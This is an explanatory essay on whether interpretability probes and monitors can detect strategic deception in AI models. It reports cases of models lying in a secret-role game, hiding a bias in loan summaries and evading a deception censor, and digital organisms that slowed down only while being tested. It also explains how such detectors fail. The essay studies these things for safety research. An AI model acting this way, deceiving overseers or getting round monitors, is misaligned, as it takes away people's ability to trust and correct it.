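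Whether deception helps a system depends on its goals. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, objected that the system in the story has a strong goal of finishing its engineering but only a reflex against deception. If honesty were also one of its goals, he argued, it would use its intelligence to look for and fix ways its plans might mislead people. Soares's essay allows for this, since one of its two solutions is a system for which deceiving the operators really wouldn't help. Byrnes and Soares disagree about how hard it would be to build one.

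Current models mislead when a situation rewards it. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, had 38 models play a game in which a player with a secret role will probably lose by admitting it. All 38 lied at least once. But some models had as few as two trials, and bluffing is normal in such games, so this is weak evidence that the same models would deceive their developers.

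The premise about general methods is the strongest, because an engineer who couldn't investigate a delay or look at a problem from another angle would be a poor one. But a check for deception could be general too. In the discussion of the essay, one reader proposed a system that checks each of its plans for deception, however it arrived at them. Another replied that this check would need the system's full intelligence, so building it might be as hard as making the system care about honesty.

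The story supports the claim that no step has to look deceptive, but it doesn't show that a detector would have nothing to find. The graph contains a number for how carefully each operator checks, and someone who knew where to look could work out the plan's purpose. The censor fails because it learned to recognise deception in one format and the system switched to another. Many of the lie-detection probes failed in a similar way on new kinds of lie, although the activations contained usable information. Mark Xu, commenting on a draft, wondered why the easiest way around the censor would be a graph search and not something more mundane, and Soares thought this was a fair question. A mundane workaround might look more like the deception a detector has learned to recognise.

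A detector could catch new combinations without anticipating every route to deception if all the routes leave some common trace.

### What a general detector needs

In the easiest case Smith and colleagues consider, the trace is a feature that must be active whenever the model deceives. This feature may cause the deception or only be a by-product of it, such as a feature that responds to false statements whoever makes them. Smith and colleagues don't expect all deception to share such a feature, because they think simpler kinds come from separate mechanisms, each specific to one behaviour.

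The opposite extreme is the table of stored replies, which gives a probe nothing to find. The philosopher Ned Block imagined such a machine in 1981. No real model could work entirely this way, because a table of every possible output of GPT-3 would need far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe, but a model could still have memorised a few specific lies.

Their chess example is more realistic, because the program in it does calculate.

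### A chess program that plays discovered attacks

A discovered attack moves one piece out of the way so that a piece behind it can attack. Suppose White has a king on h1, a rook on e1 and a knight on e5, while Black has a king on e8 and a queen on a7. The knight stands between White's rook and Black's king. If it jumps to c6, the rook gives check and the knight attacks the queen. Black has to deal with the check, and White then takes the queen.

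A very simple program can find this move. It tries every sequence of its own move, Black's reply and its next move, and counts the material left on the board, with 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook and 3 for a knight. It picks the move that gives the best result if Black makes the best reply. White starts with 8 points and Black with 9.

| White's move | Black's best reply | White's next move | White's lead |
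|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to c6 | Any legal move | Takes the queen | 8 |
| Knight to d3 | King moves away | No capture possible | −1 |
| Knight to d7 | King takes the knight | No capture possible | −4 |
| Rook to a1 | Queen takes the rook | No capture possible | −6 |

The program moves the knight to c6 because that move has the highest score, 8. It would use the same steps to find any other way of winning a queen, much as the Fermat test treats 561 like a prime. Nothing in its memory marks this move as a discovered attack. An opponent who studied its games might still notice that it plays many discovered attacks, and could prepare for them, even though no part of the program corresponds to that pattern.

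The program stores the board, so a probe could compute whether moving the knight opens a line for the rook, but the probe would then be doing the chess analysis itself.

Lewis Smith, first author on the paper about deception detectors, used a chess example in an earlier essay, *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). If DeepMind's program AlphaZero chooses a move after searching 200 moves deep, the reasons for that choice may not be stored in any part smaller than the whole system. Smith follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in calling such knowledge tacit, as opposed to explicit knowledge such as a number in a spreadsheet cell. Smith concedes that the decision itself is probably explicit, even if the reasons are not.

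AlphaZero, however, uses a neural network to guide its search, so it is not a pure example of planning by search. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) probes the network's activations for human concepts, including forks and pins, on positions from 100,000 recorded games. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) reports that research of this kind found that linear probes can detect the network's representations of "attacks" and "material advantage". Recognising common patterns helps a network judge a position quickly, but an exhaustive search does not need them.

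Language models probably resemble the network more than the search. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) examines a transformer, the type of network behind language models, that plays chess at grandmaster level by predicting moves directly. Smith and colleagues agree that a literal tree search inside a language model isn't very plausible. They offer chess as proof that a pattern of behaviour can exist without a shared internal cause, and suggest that a model that reasons at length in its activations instead of in words might be more like the chess example.

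### Intentions and algorithms

Eleni Angelou and Smith argued more generally in a 2025 post that descriptions of a program's intentions may not translate neatly into descriptions of its algorithm, or the reverse. People describe intentions when they say that a chess program wants to win the queen or that a model is trying to deceive them, and they describe the algorithm when they say which numbers the program multiplies. Interpretability research studies the algorithm, but a deception detector has to report an intention.

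Some chat models have a direction in their activations that reliably makes them refuse a request, so measuring activity along that direction is nearly the same as reading the decision. But a model might also represent one fact in several ways, depending on how someone phrases the question. In the most difficult case, an intention would be like a glider in the Game of Life, a pattern that travels steadily across a grid of cells even though the simple rules only specify when each cell turns on or off.

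Angelou and Smith suggest looking separately for each ability that strategic deception requires, such as modelling the world, oneself and the user, pursuing long-term goals, and hiding one's reasoning. A critic replied that tools that sometimes catch a model contradicting its own beliefs are already useful without a general theory. Smith mostly agreed and doubted that a probe for one bad behaviour needs such a theory, although the probe does still need labelled examples.

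### Reflexes and strategies

Smith and colleagues think the labels are the main obstacle. They adapt a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect deceives predators by its shape alone. Conditioned deception is a reaction, such as when a threatened opossum plays dead, or a dog whines at the door, as it may do because whining has got it into the garden before. A poker player who bluffs deceives strategically, choosing an action for its effect on what the opponent believes.

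Experiments can help to separate the two. If the dog's owner becomes sceptical, a dog that whines out of habit will keep whining, while one that tracks its owner's beliefs should try something else.

Conditioned deception can be effective. Around 2000, the computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying simulated organisms that copied themselves and evolved. To limit how fast they copied themselves, he tested each mutant in isolation and deleted any that was faster than its parent. Organisms evolved that slowed down during the test and sped up afterwards. When he made the test harder to recognise, they began to speed up at random, so some passed by luck. None of the organisms planned anything, so a detector of deceptive planning would have found nothing. Ofria solved the problem by removing organisms as soon as they sped up.

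The same doubt arises with language models. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, but penalised it for mentioning nationality in its summaries. It learned to describe the other applicants more critically. The model may have been planning to hide its bias, or it may have only picked up a habit of writing harsher summaries for some applicants. Smith and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because the task was narrow.

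To label such a case with confidence, researchers would need to know what the model believes and wants. They can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food or safety, and infer its beliefs from its actions. They don't know what a language model wants or believes, and in an ordinary conversation its only actions are its statements.

Role-play makes deception harder to identify. In one honesty test, the model plays a Secret Service agent, and the president asks about a possible security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied that anything was wrong but also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. When the researchers asked it who would write prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. In another test, a user said the right answer would help build a bioweapon and demanded a single-letter answer. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then told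 the user that it was trying to disrupt the plan, which defeats the purpose of lying.

A model's written reasoning can provide clear labels when it states an intention to deceive. But as with the models trained to deny a hidden goal, these labels miss any deception the model doesn't write down. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* adds that judging whether a probe's score is suspiciously high requires scores from harmless models for comparison, and that those models may write in a different style or at a different length.

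### What a deceiver has to keep track of

One reply to Soares is that a detector can instead look for the parts of a deceptive plan, such as its predictions. The chess program doesn't label the discovered attack, but its search does generate a position in which White has taken the queen. Likewise, a system that plans to mislead an operator may predict that the operator will think a request is routine, even if the system doesn't label the plan as deceptive. In *There doesn’t need to be a deception module or a deception neuron*, a forum discussion, one participant proposes checking whether an agent's predictions about the future match its stated goals. Another thinks this is probably possible but much harder than finding a "deception" neuron.

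A model can track someone's beliefs without deceiving them, as a teacher does when correcting a student's mistakes. To identify deception, a detector would have to establish that the model expects its message to leave the reader believing something, that it represents this belief as false, and that it chose the message for that effect. If a detector got each of these right 90% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all three right about 73% of the time.

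Some deception might lack one of the ingredients. Smith's example is bullshit, where a speaker says what the listener wants to hear without caring whether it is true. The system in Soares's story tracks how carefully the operators check, and perhaps never represents what they believe. A probe for beliefs might miss this kind of deception, while a probe for how closely people are checking could catch it.

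In practice, models usually write out complicated plans. Smith and colleagues judged in late 2025 that models that deceive strategically reliably state the intention in their reasoning, and struggle to carry out complex plans without written reasoning. A monitor could therefore catch the deception by reading the text. Smith and colleagues also warned that this may not last, because models are becoming able to do more without writing and might learn to encode their reasoning or stop reasoning in words.

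Otherwise, a probe needs a consistent by-product, and features already labelled as deception haven't reliably provided one. DeLeeuw and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many separate features, which a language model then labels. When models lied in the game, features labelled "deception and betrayal" or "deception and manipulation" mostly stayed inactive. The only reliably active one concerned secrecy. In Llama 3.3 70B, turning deception features up or down didn't stop the lies, although the same method did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

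This may only mean that the labels are poor. Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on features of this kind from Gemma-2-27B, and these detected lies about as well as probes on the ordinary activations, or slightly worse. The features therefore still contained information about lying. DeLeeuw and colleagues also found that unlabelled features separated two groups of responses to an offer of insider information. But the model made the trade in one group and refused in the other, so the features may have reflected trading rather than deception. In the smaller of two models, the most distinctive features concerned subjects such as securities regulation and trade execution.

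### Evidence that would favour each side

Soares's view would gain support if a model trained against all known kinds of deception found a new way to mislead its overseers, and probes for the old kinds detected it no better than chance. Researchers would need to check that the deception was strategic, for instance by changing what the overseers know and seeing whether the model changes what it tells them. The result would be much stronger if a probe trained on the new deception also failed, because the model's internal state could then lack any trace of the deception, whereas the earlier probes might only have learned the wrong trace.

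The opposite view would gain support if a single probe, trained on simple lies, still worked at a strict threshold when a model devised its own deception without writing the plan down. Existing probes often lose accuracy on new kinds of lie, which supports Soares's view. But researchers instructed or trained models to tell most of those lies, so the results are weaker evidence about strategies a model devises itself.

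Smith and colleagues propose testing whether a lie detector helps a player win games, which avoids the need to label individual lies. Two equally good players compete in a game where lying sometimes helps, so each should win half the time. The researchers then give one player the detector. Over 1,000 games without draws, that player would rarely win more than 53% by luck, so winning 56% would be good evidence that the detector helps. It would have to help in several different games, because in a game like Werewolf, where players with one secret role have most reason to lie, it could succeed just by recognising the role. A practical difficulty is that current models may struggle to lie well without private written notes, and a player who could read those notes would probably spot the lies without the detector.
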